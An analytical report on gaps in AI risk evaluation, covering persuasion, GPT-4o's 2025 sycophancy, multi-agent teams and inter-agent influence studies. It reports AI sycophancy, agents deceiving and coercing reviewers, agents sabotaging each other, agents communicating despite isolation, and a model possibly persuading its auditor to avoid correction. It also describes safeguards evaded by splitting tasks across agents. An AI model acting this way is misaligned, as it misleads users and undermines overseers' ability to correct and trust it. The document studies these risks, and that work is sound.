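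Small influences may also add up over many contacts. Suppose an assistant's slant moves a user's opinion by 0.2 points a week, and the user keeps a share r of the accumulated shift from each week to the next. The shift eventually levels off at:

0.2 / (1 − r)

The total levels off at 2 points if the user keeps 90% each week, and at 10 if the user keeps 98%. The experiments with human experts had margins of error of about 1.5 points, so a test of a single week's use would not have detected the slant in either case. The retention rates here are invented, because researchers have not established whether repeated conversations with AI reinforce each other or soon stop having further effect.

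### Persuading a few people who matter

An average also hides rare successes. If a model moves one person in 200 by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is a quarter of a point, well within the margin of error. This would hardly matter in a referendum, but a criminal who writes to 200 network administrators may need only one of them to hand over a password, and a model acting to avoid correction may need to convince only the person who audits it.

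Most people in such positions have colleagues, procedures and professional reasons to be suspicious, so they may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants. A test on the general public could therefore also overstate the danger to them. Evaluators would have to test people who do the job, with their usual checks in place.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery can influence people too, and in April 2025 OpenAI found that its tests had missed it in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said that 500 million people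 were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company released the model because of its good scores, despite the testers' vague unease.

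The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it used the same kind of rating as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings teaches a model to flatter, and a trial that counts thumbs-up will record an improvement. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the problem, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

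The usual persuasion test would probably have missed the problem as well. Evaluators assign the model an opinion to argue for and measure how far people move towards it, but a sycophantic model adopts the user's existing opinion. Someone who rates an unwise plan at 80 before the conversation may still rate it at 80 afterwards, but be more willing to carry it out.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much harm the update did, because the company did not report how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour as a result. The episode is therefore much better evidence of a gap in the testing than of a powerful effect on users. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that it would block a release over a model's behaviour even if testers' judgment was the only evidence.

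### The sceptical case

There are good reasons to doubt that AI persuasion will have much effect outside experiments. The participants had agreed to take part and were earning about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation with an AI or human persuader took 14 minutes. In everyday life, most people who receive a political message can delete it. Long conversations full of facts worked best but may be the hardest kind to get people to have, which Hackenburg and colleagues called perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

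Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people by 13 points, but only 1% of voters agree to talk to it. The average shift among all voters is 0.13 points, or about 0.02 if only a seventh of the effect remains on election day. An advertisement that moved people by half a point but reached half the voters would produce an average shift of 0.25 points before any fading. The number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than its effect on each of them.

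The measured actions, giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition, also required much less commitment than changing one's vote or refusing a vaccine. And AI will often replace other persuasion instead of adding to it. If a campaign replaces its canvassers with a chatbot, the gain is only the difference between the two, which had shrunk to 1.5 points by the follow-up. Rival campaigns can use the same models, so some of their effects may cancel out.

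Some sceptical arguments are weaker. Studies so far have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated reduces their effect, which counts against the argument that people might learn to dismiss anything they know an AI wrote. The difference was also still there months later, which would be hard to explain if participants had just told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

Together, these points make a strong case against expecting a campaign's chatbot to swing an election by itself. They apply less well to a general assistant, because its users start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The arguments about reach are also of little use when the target is a single official or engineer.

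### OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. It removed the category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of 15 April 2025, which appeared ten days before the release of the sycophantic update. Under the new rules, the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
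- Evaluators can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- A plausible threat model leads to harm on that scale.
- Nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021, at least at the same scale or cost.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead set rules for how its models behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole.

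The decision is defensible under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because it's hard to trace thousands of deaths to a change in opinions. The requirement that evaluators can measure the capability is more troubling, because a company that follows it will stop tracking a risk when nobody has a good test for it, which is also when the company is most likely to underestimate the risk. OpenAI created a separate list of research categories, partly for capabilities that evaluators can't yet measure well, but it left persuasion off that list too. The list mentions social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information, only as one of the skills a model might need to carry out a long attack by itself.

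Google, by contrast, announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and a company representative told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgment with a written safety case.

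This definition covers actions as well as opinions, and it allows for influence that builds up over time. The tests Google DeepMind (2026) described in March also measure actions and opinions. They compare a model explicitly told to steer people with one that was not, and with a condition that uses no AI. They measure efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model tries it).

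But Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change considerably. The framework does not define how large a "substantial" change in belief would be, so Google has a lot of freedom to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Google also recommends only moderate security for such a model, because manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI reasoned similarly about harms that people can put right, but concluded that it should stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

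As of 1 September 2026, OpenAI covered manipulation in its legal compliance framework but had not restored persuasion to its own list of tracked risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI announced this document, it listed harmful manipulation among the risks covered, but added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the Preparedness Framework after a series of security problems, but did not mention persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

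Google's choice fits the evidence better than OpenAI's. Since OpenAI made its decision, researchers have shown that models can out-persuade experts and get people to act. Nobody has yet measured the effects of long relationships with models. A loosely worded threshold at least gives a company a reason to keep testing.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would follow people who use an assistant for their own purposes and aren't paid for each conversation. Researchers could tell volunteers that their assistant might favour one side on some issues, assign the slant at random, and record what the volunteers think and do over six months.

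Evaluators are underrating persuasion if the volunteers' opinions move further each month, or if the slant changes decisions that require them to give something up. They are also underrating it if models often succeed in realistic tests against the people who approve payments, review software or audit AI systems, even when the average effect on the public stays small.

Persuasion is overrated if most volunteers ignore the slant, if ten conversations have no more effect than one, or if the effect disappears once people hear from the other side. Repeated failure to persuade well-prepared officials would also suggest that it is overrated, provided the models had as much time and information as a real attacker.

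Such studies would have to be large. Suppose 60% of people would vote anyway and an assistant raises turnout by one percentage point. Researchers would need about 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. They would need far fewer to detect a 10-point shift on an opinion scale, which is one reason experiments on opinions are much more common.

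## Coordination: testing one agent when many can work together

Persuasion experiments usually pair one model with one person, and most hacking tests score one agent at a time. But companies now run agents in teams of dozens or hundreds. A team can make more attempts than one agent and divide up the work, so it may do better than a single agent's score suggests. It may also do worse, because agents in a team spend effort on messages and copy each other's mistakes.

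### Twenty attempts at a 5% task

Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An evaluator who ran the agent 20 times and averaged the results would correctly report a 5% success rate. But anyone who runs 20 agents has a better than even chance that at least one will succeed.

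This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. A 5% average could also mean that the agent always succeeds on one task in twenty and always fails on the rest, in which case 20 attempts are no better than one. If instead half the tasks are impossible for the agent and it has a 10% chance on each of the others, 20 attempts would succeed on about 44% of all the tasks.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents this similar will often get stuck at the same point too.

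Attempts can also interfere with each other. If each failed break-in has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting in falls from 64% to about 21%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when a password works, but someone with 20 different answers to a hard research question may not know which is right. Picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%. Using a checker that accepts every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones raises it to about 33%.

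### What teamwork adds and what it costs

A group of agents can be much more likely to finish a job if they share their progress than if they work separately. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent has a 50% chance at each but must start again after any failure. One agent finishes about once in a thousand runs, and the chance that at least one of 20 separate agents finishes in one run each is about 2%. If the agents share every finished step so that the others can continue from there, the team fails at a step only when all 20 agents do, and it finishes the job more than 99.99% of the time.

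A single agent that saved its progress and tried each step up to 20 times would do just as well, but more slowly. Dividing the work can add something that retries don't when agents have different tools or skills, much as Egypt's missiles and infantry covered each other's weaknesses in 1973.

Sharing work also spreads mistakes. If 5% of the shared steps are wrong and nobody notices, a ten-step chain is free of errors only about 60% of the time, and when it does contain an error, all 20 agents are building on it.

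Communication between agents also uses tokens. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and 499,500 for a thousand. In the web development tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Teams of eight don't necessarily produce the best software, though.

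### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995, so the task was to write out every step in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check the logic. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean, while one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to work on next.

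The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had helped design. The platform mapped which statements depended on which others, so any agent could see what was ready to prove. As with the scaffolds in hacking tests, an evaluator who had seen only the first setup would have badly underrated the agents.

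*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. One agent assigned tasks to the other 999, which shared notes and finished work through a database. The agents used a third as many tokens as the first team. But they also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the first run, so the speed-up can't all be due to the larger team.

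The teams' clearest gain was time. The first proof took about six billion tokens, and one agent at 100 tokens a second would need almost two years to write that many. The work also suited a team unusually well because it splits into thousands of smaller theorems, and Lean rejects faulty proofs, so agents could use each other's results without copying errors.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

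A fairer comparison gives the single agent as much computing as the whole team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using the same prompts and tools throughout. They tested four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and the software joined their answers. The other three used a coordinator, a debate among equals, or a mixture of the two. They ran 260 combinations across six benchmarks.

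| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best kind of team raised performance on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

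Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to how well the work divides. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Making an object in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams still had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost at once. Messages between the agents used up computing that they needed for the task.

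Independent agents were the worst kind of team on five of the six benchmarks. This is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated attempts, because the software joined the agents' answers without comparing them or choosing between them, so the system had no way to pick out a successful one.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. These figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many tasks went wrong. The teams' error rates on tasks were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

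For an evaluator worried about misuse, the average of −0.3% matters much less than the best results. An attacker can go back to one agent if a team does worse, so a bad team result does not lower the estimate of what the attacker can do. Attackers also don't have to keep to an equal budget. The study used teams of no more than four agents, running models from 2025, so its results are little evidence about what a team of 1,000 could do today.

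### Shared code and scattered facts

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 used newer models and larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, discussing their work on a forum and reviewing each other's findings. Anthropic compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section of the code alone. With the model Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent ones found 21 using 6.5 million.

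The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the independent agents. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore came from letting the agents decide where to search. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and the team missed nine that the independent agents found.

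Agents in that search did not depend on each other's work. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together, every game was bad, whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive. Agents running two older models kept proposing conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Testing how well each model writes code alone would not have revealed these differences.

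Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. An evaluator who tested one agent with all the facts would have greatly overestimated how well most of these groups would choose with the same information.

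Agents that work for different people have another problem, because each tries to satisfy its own user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Simple rules sometimes helped. A designated leader and clear priorities improved the use of a shared budget, and more food orders succeeded when agents had to read their messages before ordering. The paper turns three of the environments into a benchmark with 74 scenarios.

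### One agent influencing another

Most of these experiments score the group's final result. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested something narrower: whether one agent can change what another does by persuasion, deception or coercion. They used five scenarios:

- An agent asks a compliance reviewer to approve a plan that breaks a data protection policy.
- An agent submits code with a security flaw to a code reviewer.
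- An agent asks for approval of a research report that departs from the study's registered plan.
- Two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users.
- Two agents do AI safety research together, and one tries to steer the other into an unproductive direction.

In the first three, the second agent has the authority to say no, and normally does. Each conversation has at most eight turns.

A simple count of approvals would not show whether an agent refused to manipulate anyone, tried and failed, or won approval for some other reason. Smith and colleagues therefore separated intent, attempt and effect. They told the first agent which method to use, had other models check the transcript to see whether it used that method, and compared the outcome with conversations in which it had no such instruction. For deception, they also asked the agent afterwards whether it had said anything it believed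 to be false.

The table gives the rise in approvals, in percentage points, across the three review scenarios.

| Method | When the agent tried the method | In all runs with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The first column excludes runs in which the agent broke the rules in its instructions. The gap for coercion is mostly due to refusals, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. An evaluator who saw only the 5.7 might conclude that threats hardly work, even though many of the agents made none. But the 15.0 is probably too high, because the runs in which an agent tried coercion were not a random sample. An analysis that adjusted for this put the effect at roughly 6 to 10 points.

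It is also doubtful that the threats themselves won the approvals. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 made almost none, but both got approval 18% of the time. Reviewers who approved after a threat never cited it as a reason. Persuasion was also hard to isolate, because 57% of the persuasion transcripts from the review scenarios contained a false claim, even though the agents were told not to invent facts.

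Persistence may explain part of each of these effects. The comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while an agent instructed to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a rejection. If a reviewer had a 10% chance of approving after each message, four messages would raise the chance of approval to about 34%, even if the agent had no skill at persuasion.

### How much depends on the other model

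The results varied widely by pairing. In the research scenario, persuasion made the second agent change direction 21 percentage points more often on average. When both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was over 62 points, while several other models had little or no detectable effect on any partner.

In the scheduling scenario, whether persuasion helped or backfired could depend on the partner. Persuasion won the first agent its preferred time in 36% of runs, compared with 3% without it, but another 35% ended with no meeting at all. This often happened with Sonnet 4.6 as the partner, because the first agent turned down the compromise Sonnet offered. Persuasion backfired in five of the six pairings with Sonnet 4.6 as the partner, but helped in seven of the twelve with the other two partners. Two evaluators who each tested only one partner could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

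Smith and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, so they could not see whether influence builds up or fades as it passes through a larger group. They also did not control for agents guessing that they were in a test. Because they told the agents to manipulate, the experiment is a much better measure of what agents can do to each other than of what they would do unprompted.

### Could a group be dangerous when its members are not?

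Some researchers expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in groups of AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that a harmful project may need several abilities that no single system has. One system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Together they might be able to design a dangerous chemical, even though each could pass its own safety test.

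Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do. They describe a "patchwork AGI" in which many specialised agents pass work to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. Businesses would have an economic reason to build the pieces, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. But there might be no single company that builds the whole system and is therefore responsible for testing it. The group's abilities could also jump if someone introduced better software for assigning the work.

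Hammond and colleagues admitted that this was speculative, and that they knew of no clearly risky example involving advanced AI agents. The closest evidence in their report is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, who combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had lost its safeguards. Asked to write deliberately vulnerable code, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but the two succeeded 43% of the time together, because the weaker model could pass the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the stronger one.

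This is good evidence that safeguards can fail in combination, but weaker evidence of a new capability, because the stronger model may have been able to write the code all along and refused. Evaluators who test a model with its refusals switched off, as AISI did in its hacking tests, might have found the ability without a second model. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety often does not carry over from agents to groups, and cites a case that is also better evidence of failed safeguards than of a new capability. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents.

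The financial analysis results are better evidence about capability, since the teams beat a single agent with the same model, tools and budget. The single agent succeeded 35% of the time and the best kind of team 63%, so a developer with a 50% threshold would have judged the single agent safe even though the team exceeded that threshold. But the single agent could do the task some of the time, and none of these experiments has shown a group reliably doing something dangerous that its members could not do at all.

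A patchwork also needs its members to pool what they know, and most of the models in Anthropic's experiment with private facts were bad at this. Mythos 5 did much better, which suggests that this obstacle may not last. Stronger models could also make the patchwork less necessary, and if one agent can do the whole job, testing that agent will reveal the danger. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours. A few months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

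The argument is more convincing about behaviour. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The job would have been routine for an agent working alone, but the three locked one another out and sabotaged each other's work, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 eventually ended in a truce. Agents may also form a group that nobody planned. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated and worked together even though they were meant to be isolated.

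Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone. This would test the argument directly, but evaluators would have to choose which groups to run. Twelve models can form 66 pairs and 495 groups of four, before anyone varies the tools or the division of labour. Developers had published very little testing of this kind by August 2026. In the reports that companies publish with new models, Anderson found only some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

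## What the cases share, where they differ and which checks would help

The military, nuclear and AI cases together include all four ways of missing a channel. But two of the largest errors were overestimates in which the assessors overlooked no channel.

| Case | What assessors could see | Channel that mattered | How they missed it | Error | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfa submarine | Bright hull sections, reports of a tiny crew | Titanium welding in argon-filled halls | Experts judged it unworkable | Too low | Naval Intelligence overruled the experts, then sensors measured the speed |
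| Suez crossing, 1973 | Missile belt, crossing drills, water hoses | Known weapons combined for a limited aim | Wrong measure of success | Too low | The attack itself |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear material, some purchases | Electromagnetic enrichment in undeclared buildings | Judged unworkable, and outside the inspectors' rules | Too low | A defector, photographs, inspectors with wider powers |
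| Bomber and missile gaps | Air displays, factory floor space, missile tests | Familiar bombers and missiles | They didn't miss it | Too high | Tail numbers, spy planes, satellites |
| Iraq, 2002 | Old programmes, obstruction of inspectors | Weapons programmes Iraq had once had | They didn't miss it | Too high | The search after the invasion |
| AI hacking tests | Scores under small token budgets | Longer runs and better scaffolds | Outside the test's limits | Too low | Reruns with more tokens or new software |
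| AISI's cyber test, July 2026 | Progress through a simulated network | Writing to real people | Nobody expected it | Risk too low | Security staff noticed unusual data |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good scores and user ratings | Flattery | Wrong measure | Risk too low | Experience after release |
| Political persuasion | Changes of opinion | Getting supporters to act | Wrong measure | Too low for actions | Experiments with real petitions |
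| Teams of agents | One agent's score | Division of labour | Outside the test | Either way | Tests of whole teams |

Some cases fit more than one description. Israeli analysts had not worked out how Egypt would combine its weapons. They also judged Egypt's plan by whether it could defeat the Israeli army, which was not the plan's purpose.

The corrections have more in common than the errors do. In most cases, assessors needed a different kind of evidence, because more of the same would have helped very little. Tail numbers undermined a bomber estimate that rested on factory floor space, and petition signatures revealed an effect that opinion scales had missed. The Alfa is the main exception, because Naval Intelligence identified the hull metal largely from evidence that the sceptical experts had also seen.

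### Types of technological surprise

Another way to sort the cases is by what the other side did. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report on US Army research, uses four types from a 2009 symposium:

- **Breakthrough:** a major advance in science or engineering, such as American stealth aircraft. This type is rare.
- **Secret advance:** the technology may be old, but nobody expected the other side to have it. The example is Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher.
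- **Early arrival:** one side progresses faster than expected, as Britain did with radar before the Battle of Britain.
- **New use:** one side applies existing resources in a new way, as Germany did with its tank divisions in France in 1940.

Iraq's programme was a secret advance rather than a breakthrough, since its enrichment method dated from the 1940s. The Alfa submarine was also a secret advance, although welding thick titanium in a shipyard was arguably a breakthrough too. Egypt's crossing was a new use, as was the agent's behaviour in July 2026, when it used a connection meant for downloads to press a stranger to accept harmful code. None of the three military and nuclear underestimates was an early arrival, the kind of surprise Americans feared from Soviet missiles after Sputnik.

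The committee thinks research spending is best suited to preventing breakthroughs and early arrivals. If so, more research would have done little for Israel in 1973. It might have helped with the Alfa, because an American yard that had tried welding in an argon-filled hall would have known the method could work.

The typology excludes the missile gap because it covers only capabilities that turned out to be real. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define strategic surprise more broadly in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. They include Iraq in 2002, because analysts expected weapons and found none, and they note that many announced breakthroughs turn out to be hype. They also suggest that unplanned uses may now be a greater risk than new inventions. Suez and the July test fit that view, but two examples can't establish it.

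A country can also know about a channel and still be unprepared for it. The National Academies describe how Germany tested metal strips that confuse radar, then stopped the work because it feared Britain would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. Britain developed the strips anyway and used them against German radar.

### How often are estimates wrong?

The Alfa, Suez and Iraq are famous because analysts got them wrong. Few people write about a correct estimate that a country had no secret programme. So famous surprises can't show how often analysts miss a capability, or what share of the misses involve an unfamiliar channel.

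Studies that score many estimates are better evidence. Alex Bollfrass found that underestimates of nuclear programmes had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, but he also reports in Good Authority that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time. If 95% were correct and the errors split ten to one, about 45 of every 1,000 estimates would be too low and 5 too high. Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that analysts nearly always guess too low, although they would have done so less than 5% of the time.

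A high success rate can hide a serious weakness. If only 50 of those 1,000 estimates concerned a country with a secret programme, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time and miss every programme. Bollfrass's article doesn't report how hard the questions were. But he found that continental European services got half their estimates wrong, which suggests that "no" was not always a safe answer.

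Two of his other results fit the idea that analysts overlook routes. Estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for programmes that relied heavily on imports, although foreign purchases should be easier to track. The complexity result is only weak support, because a complex programme has more routes for analysts to miss but also more details for them to get wrong.

Analysts can improve with practice. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, an improvement the article attributes to learning from early failures. However, the article covers intentions, and analysts who judge a government's intentions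 well may still misjudge its technical capabilities.

Experts overrated the V-2 rocket, an unfamiliar weapon, but they can also underrate a familiar one. The United States had built an atomic bomb itself, yet the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came at least five years earlier than American estimates, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin.

Hindsight also makes the cases harder to judge. The importance of the Egyptian exercise with water hoses became obvious after the 1973 war. If Israeli observers had recorded 200 unusual pieces of equipment and training over several years, and five had later proved important, an analyst who raised the alarm over every one would have been wrong 195 times. The government had already spent heavily on one false alarm in May 1973.

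It is also easy to decide afterwards that a channel was unfamiliar. To test the claim fairly, assessors would have to write down in advance which routes they had checked and how likely they thought it was that another route would work. Researchers could then score those judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments of uncertainty by nearly 2,000 national security officials, so scoring on a large scale is possible. That study is about overconfidence, which can produce errors in both directions. An analyst may be too sure that a submarine is impossible, or too sure that Iraq has restarted its weapons programme.

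### When AI tests promise too much

Scores can also make AI models look more useful than they are. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and judges them by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on those tasks.

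Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark.

Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, and better scaffolds might raise the scores. Its result is also weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, since a hacker may need only one success in twenty attempts rather than the reliably good work an employer needs. But anyone who took the benchmark index as a measure of readiness for a research job would have overrated these models.

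A laboratory trial compares forecasts with results more directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without their safety filters.

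| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and skilled forecasters expected to finish | 12% | 27% |
| Finished the core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

If the forecast had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, but those results evidently did not show how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

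The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast's implied ratio of 2.25. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

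Experts had also misjudged which tasks would be hard. In the internet-only group, 55% managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling the DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected. An evaluator who had chosen cell culture as the bottleneck to test would therefore have tested the wrong step.

Tests without laboratory work give a different impression. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, cites a study of non-experts who tried to write a workable procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with an advanced model as for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices entirely on written, multiple-choice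 and coding tasks. Such studies are quicker and safer than laboratory work, but they can't show whether a person could carry out the procedure.

### Where the comparison with intelligence work breaks down

An AI evaluator can repeat a test many times, which no intelligence analyst could do with a foreign state. If a model fails a task in all 3,000 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's success rate under those conditions is below about 0.1%. By the summer of 1958, the CIA had only six Soviet ICBM tests to work from and could not ask for more.

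AI evaluators can also change one condition at a time. AISI raised the token budget and scores rose, and Project Naptime replaced the scaffold while keeping the same model. Nobody could rerun the October 1973 war without Egypt's missile belt to see how much the belt had mattered. AI evaluators therefore have less excuse for some of their errors. They also set their own token caps, whereas clouds and Soviet air defences limited what American analysts could photograph.

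But AI changes much faster than a navy does. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its benchmark index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen about 20 points between the start of the laboratory trial in June 2025 and December 2026. That is roughly twice the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, which came out seven months apart.

A released model also has many more people looking for new uses than the Soviet Navy had for the Alfa. If 500 million people use a model and one in ten million finds a dangerous route, 50 people have found it, and any of them can publish it. The evaluators may never have seen the tools those people use.

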